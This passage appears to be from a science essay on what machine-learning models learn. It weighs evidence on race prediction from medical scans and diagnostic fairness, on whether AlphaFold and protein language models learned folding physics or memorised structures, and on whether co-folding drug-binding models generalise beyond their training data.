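Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category, not a genetic one. Radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could identify a patient's race from a scan.

On chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and 0.96 to 0.98 at other hospitals. On chest CT scans, the AUROC was 0.96 on data from the training source and 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside datasets. Networks trained on neck X-rays reached 0.92, and those trained on mammograms reached 0.81.

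The researchers then tested possible explanations. In the first four rows of the table, they predicted race from the suspected cause alone, so a low score counts against that explanation. In the last two rows, they predicted race from images with the suspected cause reduced or removed, so a high score counts against that explanation.

| Suspected explanation | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
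| Breast tissue | Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.95 for Black patients |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.95–0.96 for Black patients |

The tests show that none of the recorded factors can account for most of the networks' success, but they don't rule out the body as the source. Two people with the same body-mass index can have chests of different shapes. Gichoya and colleagues also could not check whether some bone remained visible after they clipped the images.

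The researchers next degraded the images. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, the networks still scored above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels they did better than chance. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole.

The signal must therefore be spread across the image, not confined to one marker or organ. A difference in tissue throughout the body would explain this, but a difference in exposure or processing would explain it equally well.

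### How much comes from making the image?

Networks may not need the positions of features in a chest X-ray to identify a patient's race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested predictions from counts of the pixels in each shade of grey. These counts contain no information about shapes, because rearranging the pixels would not change them. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that race was identifiable from the counts alone. Exposure settings and the amount of dense tissue in the chest both affect the counts, so either could explain the result.

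Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical factors such as the X-ray view contribute strongly to race prediction. Staff usually take front-to-back chest X-rays with a portable machine at the bedside, and back-to-front ones with the patient standing. If the proportions of these two views differ between racial groups, the view helps to predict race.

The features that Lang and colleagues found show how hard it is to separate the causes. More prominent bones raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black. This could reflect bone density, but the panel warned against assuming that such a difference was biological. A higher collarbone lowered the probability. The collarbone tends to appear higher in portable X-rays, and in that dataset, a larger share of portable X-rays than of other X-rays came from White patients. The panel thought this might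 explain the link but did not consider the question settled.

Gichoya and colleagues had already tested whether equipment explained their results. Their networks still predicted race when trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location, and they also worked at outside hospitals, so a local quirk alone is unlikely to explain the predictions. The view in a chest X-ray could still explain some of them, because staff at many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, but it cannot explain predictions from mammograms.

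Later work on heart scans also suggests that networks use both features of the body and image artefacts. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks predicted race from magnetic resonance images of the heart with very high accuracy. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and fell when they cropped the images tightly around it. Attribution maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts.

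*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that networks predict race from medical images largely through non-biological confounders, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Its method describes in words how sets of X-rays differ. This can identify possible cues but can't measure how much of a network's success depends on each one. The way staff make the images very probably explains part of that success, but how much is still unknown.

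### Do diagnostic networks use race?

Gichoya and colleagues could predict race from the features of a network trained to detect disease. Such a network may encode race without using it, just as the ultrasound network encoded the scanner model but apparently made little use of it. Glocker and colleagues examined whether the result means that the network uses race.

They froze several networks and trained only a new last layer to predict race from chest X-rays:

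| What the frozen network had learned from | AUROC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 |
| Chest X-rays of White patients only, to detect disease | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet a probe could predict race from its features as well as from those of the disease networks. A successful probe is therefore very weak evidence that a diagnostic network uses race.

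Glocker and colleagues then checked whether error rates differed between groups of patients. When a network wrongly reports "no finding", a sick patient may miss treatment. The researchers set each network to make this mistake for 20% of all patients who had a finding. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, the rate was 23% for Black patients. It fell to 20% after the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. Differences in age and disease rates could therefore explain the gap, even if the network did not use race.

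Glocker and colleagues could not explain every gap this way. The network detected 71% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 77% in White patients. After resampling, the rates were 72% and 78%, so the gap remained. They found no strong evidence that race information caused it. Wrong labels are another possible cause, especially if doctors had systematically misdiagnosed some groups.

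Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found stronger signs that networks use demographic information. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the training method and the patient attribute studied. Networks whose features contained more information about an attribute tended to have larger differences between groups in how often they missed diagnoses. For race, in networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71.

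Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. A correlation across networks does not prove this, because a training setting could affect both the features and the gap. Researchers could test it directly by changing only the race signal in an X-ray and checking whether the network's diagnosis changed, but nobody has isolated that signal well enough to do so.

### Corrections that did not carry over

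Several training methods could reduce the gaps, whatever their cause. One gave more weight to the group with the worst results, and another penalised features that revealed the attribute. On new X-rays from Boston, networks trained with these methods could nearly close the gaps while keeping a similar overall AUROC. In some cases other measures got worse, such as how equally the predicted risks matched real disease rates across groups.

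Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but networks that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, they tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was only weakly positive.

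In another test, a network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding had nearly equal error rates for men and women. When the researchers tested it at a hospital in Boston, the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Similar error rates at one hospital therefore did not guarantee similar rates at the other.

Networks whose features contained the least information about the patient's demographic group had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than networks chosen for having the smallest gap on familiar data. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, so the evidence about race comes from one outside dataset, while the evidence about age and sex is broader.

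Changing the images during training can also help. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched and distorted chest X-rays. Networks trained this way were worse at identifying race, and differences in diagnostic error rates fell by 5.5% between racial groups and by 22.2% between the sexes.

Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to a box around the lungs. On X-rays from a new hospital, the AUROC of a probe that predicted race from the network's features fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic AUROC hardly changed (0.742 to 0.738). On X-rays from the original hospital, cropping did not make race harder to predict. The probe was trained on data from the original hospital, so its lower score at the new one may mean that the cues it used transferred less well, not that the features contained less information about race.

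Larger models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a broadly trained model on five chest X-ray datasets. The model missed disease more often in some groups, including Black women, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists. Race could also be predicted from the model's features, but as the experiment with everyday photographs showed, that alone does not explain the gaps.

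### From a stable correlation to a discovery

A surprising prediction would be more convincing with a known mechanism, replication on different equipment or a prospective trial, each of which addresses a different doubt. A mechanism explains where the pattern comes from and where it should stop working. Replication on different equipment helps to rule out a quirk of one machine, but not the effect of a practice common to many hospitals. A trial can show that using the prediction helps patients, even if nobody understands how the prediction works.

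The prediction of sex from retinal photographs is the strongest candidate for a discovery about the body. Researchers have measured anatomical differences between the sexes that account for part of the signal, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) also shows a difference. A clinical trial of the prediction would add little, since doctors already know their patients' sex.

Known changes in blood vessels partly explain how a photograph could show heart risk, but the photograph has to add something to a standard risk score. A trial could randomly assign people to care guided by the score alone or by the score and a photograph. The trial would have to be large, because at the rate of heart events in Poplin's test, a group of 10,000 people would have about 90 events in five years. With groups of that size, a 20% reduction would be hard to distinguish from chance.

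Joint damage could plausibly explain the knee-pain predictions. The most useful replication would test the predictions within racial groups, at new clinics with different machines. A trial could then test whether patients have less pain when the predictions guide treatment than when the usual grades do.

Researchers have replicated race prediction across more hospitals and kinds of scan than the other three predictions, but its mechanism is the least well explained. The view and the exposure may explain part of it. Differences in body tissue may explain another part, and those differences could reflect diet, work or other living conditions. Doctors can ask patients their race, so a trial of race prediction would serve no purpose. A trial of a diagnostic network could measure whether patients in every group benefit from it.

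## Has AlphaFold learned how proteins fold?

A predicted protein structure is easier to check than the source of a signal in a medical scan, because experimenters can measure where the protein's atoms are and compare the result with the prediction.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that determines what the protein does. Some stretches coil into helices, others line up side by side in sheets, and the overall arrangement of these pieces is called the fold. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces the prediction problem to a 1961 experiment by Anfinsen, which showed that the sequence encodes the structure, with important exceptions. Measuring a structure is slow and expensive. *Protein Language Models and Structure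 Prediction* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) counted about 190,000 measured structures, compared with 528 million sequences in one database.

### Paired mutations

All those sequences contain indirect information about structure. Related proteins descend from a common ancestor and usually keep a similar fold while their sequences diverge. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. A mutation that reverses one charge makes the two repel each other, so natural selection favours a second mutation that reverses the other charge.

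Comparing many relatives can reveal such pairs. Suppose that in 1,000 related sequences, position 20 is positive in half and negative in the other half, and the same is true of position 85. If the two positions mutated independently, they would have opposite charges in about 500 sequences. If they have opposite charges in 960, they probably touch, even though 64 other positions separate them along the chain. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of positions linked in this way are close together in space.

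Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, introduced AlphaFold 2, which makes heavy use of this signal. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, describe its main steps:

1. The input is the protein's sequence and an alignment, which lists related sequences with their matching positions lined up.
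2. A part of the network called the Evoformer extracts paired mutations from the alignment. It stores them in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which the network uses to predict distances.
3. The structure module turns the table and the sequence into a three-dimensional structure.
4. The table and the structure go back into the network for further rounds of refinement, called recycling.

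AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate its prediction is. Users can supply known structures of related proteins as templates, but these usually make little difference if the alignment is good.

### Three things the network could have learned

AlphaFold 2 might have learned a library of folds. If so, it would match each new sequence to a structure from its training data and fail on proteins whose fold was not in the library.

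AlphaFold might instead have learned to turn paired mutations into distances. This skill would extend to new folds, but only for proteins with enough relatives. It would not be knowledge of why proteins fold, because a real protein folds without any information about its relatives.

The most ambitious possibility is that AlphaFold has learned an energy function. Proteins generally settle into a structure with low free energy, which depends on how the atoms attract and repel each other and the surrounding water. A network that had learned to approximate this energy could score how well any structure suits any sequence, without using the sequences of related proteins.

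These possibilities can all be partly true, and each needs its own test.

### Ranking structures without relatives

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) proposes that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function, which scores possible shapes, and needs the sequences of related proteins mainly to guide its search. A protein chain can take too many shapes to try them all, so even a perfect energy function is of little use without a hint about where to look. On this account, the network uses paired mutations in the related sequences to find roughly the right shape, then uses the energy function to refine it.

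To test the scoring separately from the search, they used 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of decoys for each. A decoy is a computer-made candidate structure, which may be nearly right or badly wrong. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one decoy, in the place meant for a template, but no relatives. They also hid the decoy's own amino acids, because the network became overconfident when these closely matched the target sequence. Each decoy's score was

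confidence in local positions × confidence in overall shape × similarity of the output to the decoy

The last factor lowers the score if AlphaFold's output moves away from the decoy. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with the decoys' true quality, measured by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the real structure:

| Ranking method | Rank correlation with true quality | TM-score of top-ranked decoy |
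|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built for this task | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

A network that had memorised the 133 structures could also have ranked decoys by their similarity to those structures. However, when AlphaFold was given a protein's sequence without a decoy or related sequences, its predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could not simply recall the structures from the sequences. It also beat every competing ranking method on a fresh sample of proteins, using decoys from a 2020 prediction contest. These results are good evidence that AlphaFold learned something general about which structures suit which sequences.

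If the relatives mainly help with the search, another search method should partly replace them. Roney and Ovchinnikov connected two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and the other to score them, and repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, though the search sometimes got stuck on a wrong structure.

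They use "energy" loosely, to mean any function whose best values are near the real structure and which tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a given shape. Such a function need not represent any physical forces. It could consist of statistics about which amino acids tend to occur in which surroundings, and it would then be reliable only where those statistics hold.

### Training with whole kinds of fold withheld

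Retraining is a more direct test of the library explanation. DeepMind did not release the code for training AlphaFold 2, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) built OpenFold, a version that anyone can train. When fully trained, it is about as accurate as the original. On 90 proteins or parts of proteins from a 2022 contest, *OpenProteinSet* reports average scores of 73.8 out of 100 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

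The researchers then withheld parts of the training data, using a classification that sorts protein structures into four classes, such as mainly helices or mainly sheets. These classes are divided into 42 architectures, which are divided into 1,385 topologies. In one experiment, the researchers set aside 100 topologies for testing and trained models on fractions of the rest, down to 5%, or about 2,000 chains. They scored the predictions with lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and checks distances between nearby parts of the protein. Even the model trained on 5% scored almost 0.6 on the withheld topologies, about as well as the first AlphaFold, which had trained on over 100,000 chains.

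In the most extreme experiment, one network trained almost only on helical proteins and another almost only on sheet proteins. Both scored around 0.7 on proteins that contain helices and sheets. The helix-trained network got a protein made mostly of sheets partly right, but it formed the sheets poorly and added a small helix that should not have been there. Its "mainly helix" training data still contained a few sheets.

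A pure library of folds can't explain these results. But removing folds did do damage, as a test of the different versions on one common set of proteins shows:

| Share of groups available for training | Accuracy when sorted by topology | Accuracy when sorted by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Training sets with fewer groups were also smaller, but variety mattered independently of the number of examples. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

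All these networks received alignments, so the experiments mainly support the second possibility, that the networks are skilled at reading related sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues say that AlphaFold 2 generally learns how alignments relate to structures, not how sequences do. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time, and the networks trained with some folds withheld had only about that much training. Networks trained so briefly have not yet developed the decoy-ranking ability that Roney and Ovchinnikov found. Predicting structures from related sequences and scoring structures without them are therefore partly separate skills, and networks learn the first one earlier.

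### Blind tests and new proteins

Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests prediction methods on proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet released. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) reports that the average score for proteins without a usable template rose from 52.9 out of 100 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020. As in other prospective tests, the new cases may still resemble old ones. However, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, the first AlphaFold made its largest gains in 2018 on proteins with only marginal similarity to any known structure, which simple copying does not easily explain.

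Artificial proteins are a harder test because they have no natural relatives. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes a computer simulation that evolved proteins, including one whose fold does not occur among natural proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence was 41.6 out of 100 when given only that protein's sequence, and rose to 95.9 when the researchers added an alignment of its relatives from the simulation. This is consistent with AlphaFold 3 being able to use paired mutations even for an unfamiliar fold. But high confidence does not guarantee an accurate prediction, and the simulation relied on another structure-predicting network, so the result may partly reflect agreement between the two networks.

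Laboratory tests of designed proteins avoid that problem. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (Lu and Huang, 2026) describes several designs that worked, including one that binds a drug for which the main structure database had no entry. AlphaFold 3 was one of several tools used to design it, so the success is not evidence about AlphaFold alone. The paper also reports that structure predictors give high scores to many designs that then fail in the laboratory. In an analysis of 3,766 tested designs, adding physics-based measures helped separate successful designs from failures, which suggests that AlphaFold's scores don't capture all the relevant physics.

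### The route to the final structure

People often use "protein folding" to mean predicting a protein's final structure, but it also means the process by which the chain reaches that structure. Outeiral and colleagues tested whether structure predictors reproduce this process. They collected laboratory data on how 170 proteins fold. Of these, 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through intermediate structures. They modified seven prediction programs to save the structures produced on the way to an answer, and DeepMind supplied similar series of structures from AlphaFold 2.

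None of the seven programs told the two groups apart better than a rule that used only chain length. The rule had an AUROC of 0.739, and the best program had 0.675. AlphaFold 2, run only once per protein, was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the length rule. Its intermediate structures were also mostly wrong. For seven of nine proteins, the contacts in these structures had an overlap of only about 0.1 with those found by experiment, where 1 would be a perfect match. Roughly a third of its intermediate structures had clashing atoms.

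This is strong evidence that AlphaFold's steps do not imitate folding, but weaker evidence about the energy function. A program can find the lowest point in a valley without following the path of a ball rolling down it. The title of Outeiral's paper is therefore broader than its result. AlphaFold had little chance to learn the folding path, because its training data consisted of finished structures. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* notes that there are hardly any measured structures of folding intermediates.

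### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins have two stable folds and switch between them. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, is a bundle of helices, but it refolds into a sheet when RfaH binds to a particular piece of DNA and the enzyme that copies it. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds. These proteins are a useful test because a good energy function should give high scores to both folds, while a network that matches each sequence to one familiar structure should miss the other.

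Chakravarty and colleagues tested 92 fold switchers. Both folds of each were in OpenFold's training data, and so probably in AlphaFold 2's. With standard settings, AlphaFold 2 produced both folds for 11 proteins and AlphaFold 3 for seven. The most successful special method, AF-cluster, splits a protein's relatives into small groups of similar sequences and predicts a structure from each. It found both folds for 18 proteins. Pooling more than 280,000 predictions from all the methods raised the total to 32, or 35%.

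Missing information explains only some of the failures. For 56 of the proteins, an earlier analysis had found paired mutations that indicated both folds, but the AlphaFold 2 methods still missed one of the folds in 35 of them.

The researchers also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to pairs of folds. It picked the lower-energy fold half the time, no better than chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original result, because a scoring function could be good enough to reject bad structures but too coarse to separate two good ones. Most decoys are wrong, whereas both folds of a switcher are real, and which has the lower energy can depend on temperature or on what the protein is bound to.

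AlphaFold's confidence scores are harder to defend. About 30% of AF-cluster predictions matched neither known fold, but among the top-ranked predictions the share was nearly 70%. An accurate energy function should have made the share lower among the top-ranked predictions than overall. Some of these structures might be real ones that nobody has observed, but the researchers looked for known intermediates of one protein among about 1,400 predictions and found none.

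### Fold switchers outside the training set

Chakravarty and colleagues then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins that had at least one fold missing from the training data. They succeeded with only one, the protein most similar to RfaH. The success rate was 14%, compared with 35% for the familiar proteins, but with only seven cases the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 58%. Five of the seven were relatives of RfaH, so the cases were also not very independent. A later method, AFSample2, found the missing fold of another of the seven.

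One of the seven, the human protein BCCIPα, was not a confirmed fold switcher. It shares about 80% of its sequence with BCCIPβ but has a completely different structure, and AlphaFold gives it BCCIPβ's structure. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) describes similar errors with other proteins, including the immature form of the immune protein interleukin-18. In each case, AlphaFold's prediction resembled the structure of a relative that was probably in its training data. Recall would produce such errors, but reading paired mutations could too if the alignment consists mostly of relatives with the other fold.

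The team found more specific signs of recall in RfaH. Paired mutations in its relatives indicate the sheet, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the sheet on its first pass. Recycling changed the prediction to helices, even though the alignments used at each step still gave a sheet on their own. When the researchers supplied only the sequence of the switching part, without relatives, all 25 predictions were helical, although that part forms a sheet on its own in the laboratory.

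They concluded that AlphaFold 2 had memorised the helical structure, and a retraining test supports that conclusion. Bryant and Noé had trained CFold, a network with AlphaFold 2's design, on data that left out proteins' alternative structures. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) tested CFold on eight fold switchers, seven of which had one fold missing from its training data. Given full alignments, CFold predicted every fold it had trained on and none of the missing ones. For RfaH, it predicted the sheet, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts helices. In 1,300 to 4,300 predictions per protein, made with several methods, CFold produced one of the seven missing folds accurately and with high confidence, but none by Bryant and Noé's stricter standard of accuracy.

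Lee and Porter mention that CFold also predicts helices when it receives only the sequence of RfaH's switching part. CFold had never trained on that part's helical structure, so AlphaFold 2's 25 helical predictions do not prove that it had memorised the structure. The sequence may simply resemble those of other helical proteins. CFold's different answer when given the full alignment is much better evidence that the training set matters.

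It is also possible that AlphaFold 2's larger training set taught it broader principles. Schafer and Porter think this is less likely because OpenFold did nearly as well with 10,000 chains as with its full training set, and CFold had more than 50,000 structures. But the OpenFold comparison measured ordinary accuracy after short training runs, which do not produce the ability to rank decoys. The cleanest test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except the missing folds, which Schafer and Porter say would take a great deal of computing power.

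CFold's failures are also specific to large changes. Across a wider range of proteins, it predicted 57% of the alternative structures left out of its training, mostly ones in which parts of the protein moved or changed locally while most contacts stayed the same.

### Do paired mutations guide the choice of fold?

Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, argue that paired mutations do drive its successes. Lee and Porter describe the team's main test, which used RfaH and another fold switcher, Mad2. For these proteins, 12 of 345 groups of relatives led AlphaFold 2 to a correct structure at least half the time. Wayment-Steele's team then shuffled the amino acids within each column of these alignments, which keeps the mix at each position but breaks the pairing between positions. After the shuffling, AlphaFold 2 predicted correct structures less often.

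Lee and Porter gave the same 12 groups to CFold, which produced 1,200 structures, none of them consistent with experiment. They say the other team's analysis "misses the point", because the question is whether AlphaFold needs to have trained on a fold to predict it. But the two results are compatible. The shuffling suggests that AlphaFold 2 uses the pairings, and the CFold test suggests that these small groups contain too little information to build the structure from scratch. AlphaFold 2 could be using paired mutations as a cue to recall a fold from training.

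The cue may be very simple. Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026), in *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box*, found that AlphaFold's choice between two folds can sometimes be reduced to a linear classifier. Like the last layer of the ultrasound network, such a classifier calculates a weighted sum of features. It predicts one fold if the sum is above zero and the other if it isn't. Lee and Porter report that substituting one to three amino acids can change which fold AlphaFold predicts.

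That sensitivity is not necessarily a mistake, since a few mutations can make some real proteins change fold. However, AlphaFold's flips do not always match experimental results. A rule that adds up the contributions of a few amino acids, regardless of their surroundings, looks more like a shortcut than an energy calculation. But the finding covers only the choice between two folds in some fold-switching proteins, and a linear classifier could not work out the positions of all the atoms.

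Much of this evidence comes from Lauren Porter's group, which specialises in fold switchers. These proteins are unusual, so AlphaFold could fail on them and still have learned a rule that works well for the large majority of proteins, which have one main fold.

### Protein language models

Protein language models predict many structures from a single sequence, without an alignment. This counts against the idea that AlphaFold simply learned to read alignments, because a network without them should then do badly. The language models learn by filling in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences, much as a text model fills in missing words. One of them, ESM-2, is the basis of the structure predictor ESMFold.

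Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, asked whether ESM-2 had learned physics. The team included Ovchinnikov, who had proposed that AlphaFold learned an energy function. They collected 18 proteins that cells can make in a shortened form, with a piece missing from the middle of a folded region. A shortened form of myoglobin, for example, lacks two helices. Without them, water-repelling amino acids that are normally buried would be exposed, so the rest of the protein is unlikely to keep its usual shape. ESMFold predicted that the rest would keep its shape almost exactly. AlphaFold 2 predicted the same, and its structure differed from the matching part of normal myoglobin by only 0.49 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. Nobody has measured the structures of these shortened proteins, so the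 predictions are physically implausible but not proven wrong.

The researchers then examined what ESM-2 needs to predict that two parts of a protein touch. They hid the whole sequence except for two short segments, then gradually revealed more amino acids. Revealing the neighbours of the two segments restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing amino acids at random. The prediction often returned abruptly. In one protein that binds starch, ESM-2 did not predict a contact between two helices with 13 neighbours revealed on each side, but predicted it fully with 14. ESM-2 seems to recognise pairs of sequence fragments that usually touch, without needing the rest of the protein.

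A rough calculation shows that ESM-2 has room to store such pairs. There are about 20,000 protein families, and a protein of 256 amino acids has 32,640 pairs of positions, each with 20 × 20 possible combinations of amino acids. Storing a number for every combination would take about 261 billion parameters. If each position touches only about four others, storing only the pairs that touch would take about 4 billion. ESM-2's accuracy levels off at around 3 billion parameters. The match could be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that the model could hold these statistics without learning any physics.

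A library of fragment pairs is much more flexible than a library of whole folds, because new folds can contain familiar fragments. Ahdritz and colleagues likewise think that OpenFold learns more from local patterns than from whole folds, which would explain how it could predict topologies it had never trained on. A rule based on local patterns would fail on the shortened myoglobin, because the remaining fragments are all familiar and the only sign of trouble is the missing part.

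## Do models of drug binding use physics or recall known structures?

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a hollow called a binding pocket. A molecule that attaches this way is called a ligand. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins without their ligands. Newer networks, called co-folding models, predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. They include AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and the Boltz series.

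A user gives the model a protein's sequence and a line of text describing the ligand's atoms and bonds. The model starts from random positions for all the atoms and shifts them step by step into a plausible structure. Docking, an older method, needs the protein's structure as input. It tries many placements of the ligand and scores each one with approximate formulas for physical forces.

Most co-folding models still use alignments of related proteins, so paired mutations can help them predict the protein's shape. A drug has no evolutionary relatives, so the model has no comparable evidence for where it binds. To place the drug, a model could use general rules about how atoms attract and repel each other, the positions of similar ligands in its training data, or both.

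A ligand's pose is its position, orientation and shape in the pocket. To score a predicted pose, researchers lay the predicted protein over the measured one and find the distance d between the predicted and measured positions of each ligand atom. For n atoms, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

By convention, a pose is correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å), which is a little more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. This threshold allows some large errors. If 16 of a ligand's 20 atoms are 0.5 Å from their correct positions and the four atoms at one end are 4 Å from theirs, the RMSD is 1.84 Å and the pose still counts as correct.

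### Accuracy and distance from known poses

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on their Runs N' Poses benchmark, which contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. They required each prediction to have a ligand RMSD below 2 Å and to reproduce the distances between ligand atoms and protein atoms. In 8.3% of predictions, the ligand met the RMSD threshold but the distances were wrong because the model had mispredicted the surrounding pocket.

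New complexes can closely resemble old ones, so the researchers compared each with its nearest relative in the training data:

similarity = pocket coverage × pose overlap

Pocket coverage is the percentage of amino acids around the new ligand that line up with amino acids around the training ligand. Pose overlap measures how well the two ligands, laid over each other, match in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. The similarity score is the product of the two, so 90% coverage and a pose overlap of 0.5 give 45 out of 100. The calculation uses the measured pose of the new ligand, so a low score means the right answer is unlike the answers in the training data.

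All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. The trend held for both small and large pockets, and when the researchers kept only one complex from each group of similar ones. An ordinary average would hide much of this decline, because 75% of the ligands had similarity scores above 50. In PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark, 87% of the complexes also scored above 50.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar complexes are simply harder by giving a docking program the measured structure of each protein. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, which suggests that the physics of the unfamiliar complexes is no harder. The program had an advantage over the co-folding models, because the measured pocket already had the right shape for the ligand. When it used AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead, its success also fell as similarity decreased.

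The researchers also wrote a program that takes the most similar training complex, lines up the new ligand with the part it shares with the old one, and adjusts it slightly to remove overlaps. On familiar complexes, this copying with small corrections came quite close to AlphaFold 3, especially by the 2 Å criterion alone. Nobody could use the program in practice, because choosing the most similar complex requires knowing the answer.

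More training data did not change the trend. Boltz-2's data run to June 2023 and include over 25,000 more entries from the main structure database than Boltz-1's. More of the complexes released after that date were familiar to Boltz-2, but at the same level of similarity to the training data, it did no better than Boltz-1. Its average score could still rise. If a model is right on 80% of familiar complexes and 30% of unfamiliar ones, new data that raise the share of familiar complexes from 60% to 75% would raise its average from 60% to 67.5% without improving it on either kind.

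Making the predictions physically valid did not help either. In about 23% of predictions, the ligand was too close to the protein, and in 16%, part of the ligand was mirrored. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that corrects the atoms' positions during generation, fixed most of these faults, but its success rate stayed the same, since a ligand can fit into a pocket and still be upside down.

Unfamiliar proteins or pockets did not cause most failures. Even at similarities of 30 to 40, the new protein shared on average over 60% of its sequence with its nearest training example, and over 80% of the pocket lined up. The models usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand wrongly in it. Even the best of each model's 25 attempts per complex became less accurate as similarity fell, so often the model never generated the right pose.

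The main exceptions were ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes share. These ligands accounted for most of the successes at low similarity. The models had trained on them in many different pockets and may have learned a more general rule from that variety, whereas a typical drug-like molecule appears in few pockets.

### Pockets that should no longer bind

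If a model uses physics, destroying the pocket should change its prediction. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried this with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2's pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways. They then compared the predictions of four co-folding models with simulations of the physical forces:

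| Change to the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% of the time | All four models put ATP in the pocket |
| All become glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep much the same pose |
| All become phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two leave ATP entirely in the pocket, two shift it |
| Each becomes a very different amino acid | 0% | All four keep ATP in the pocket |

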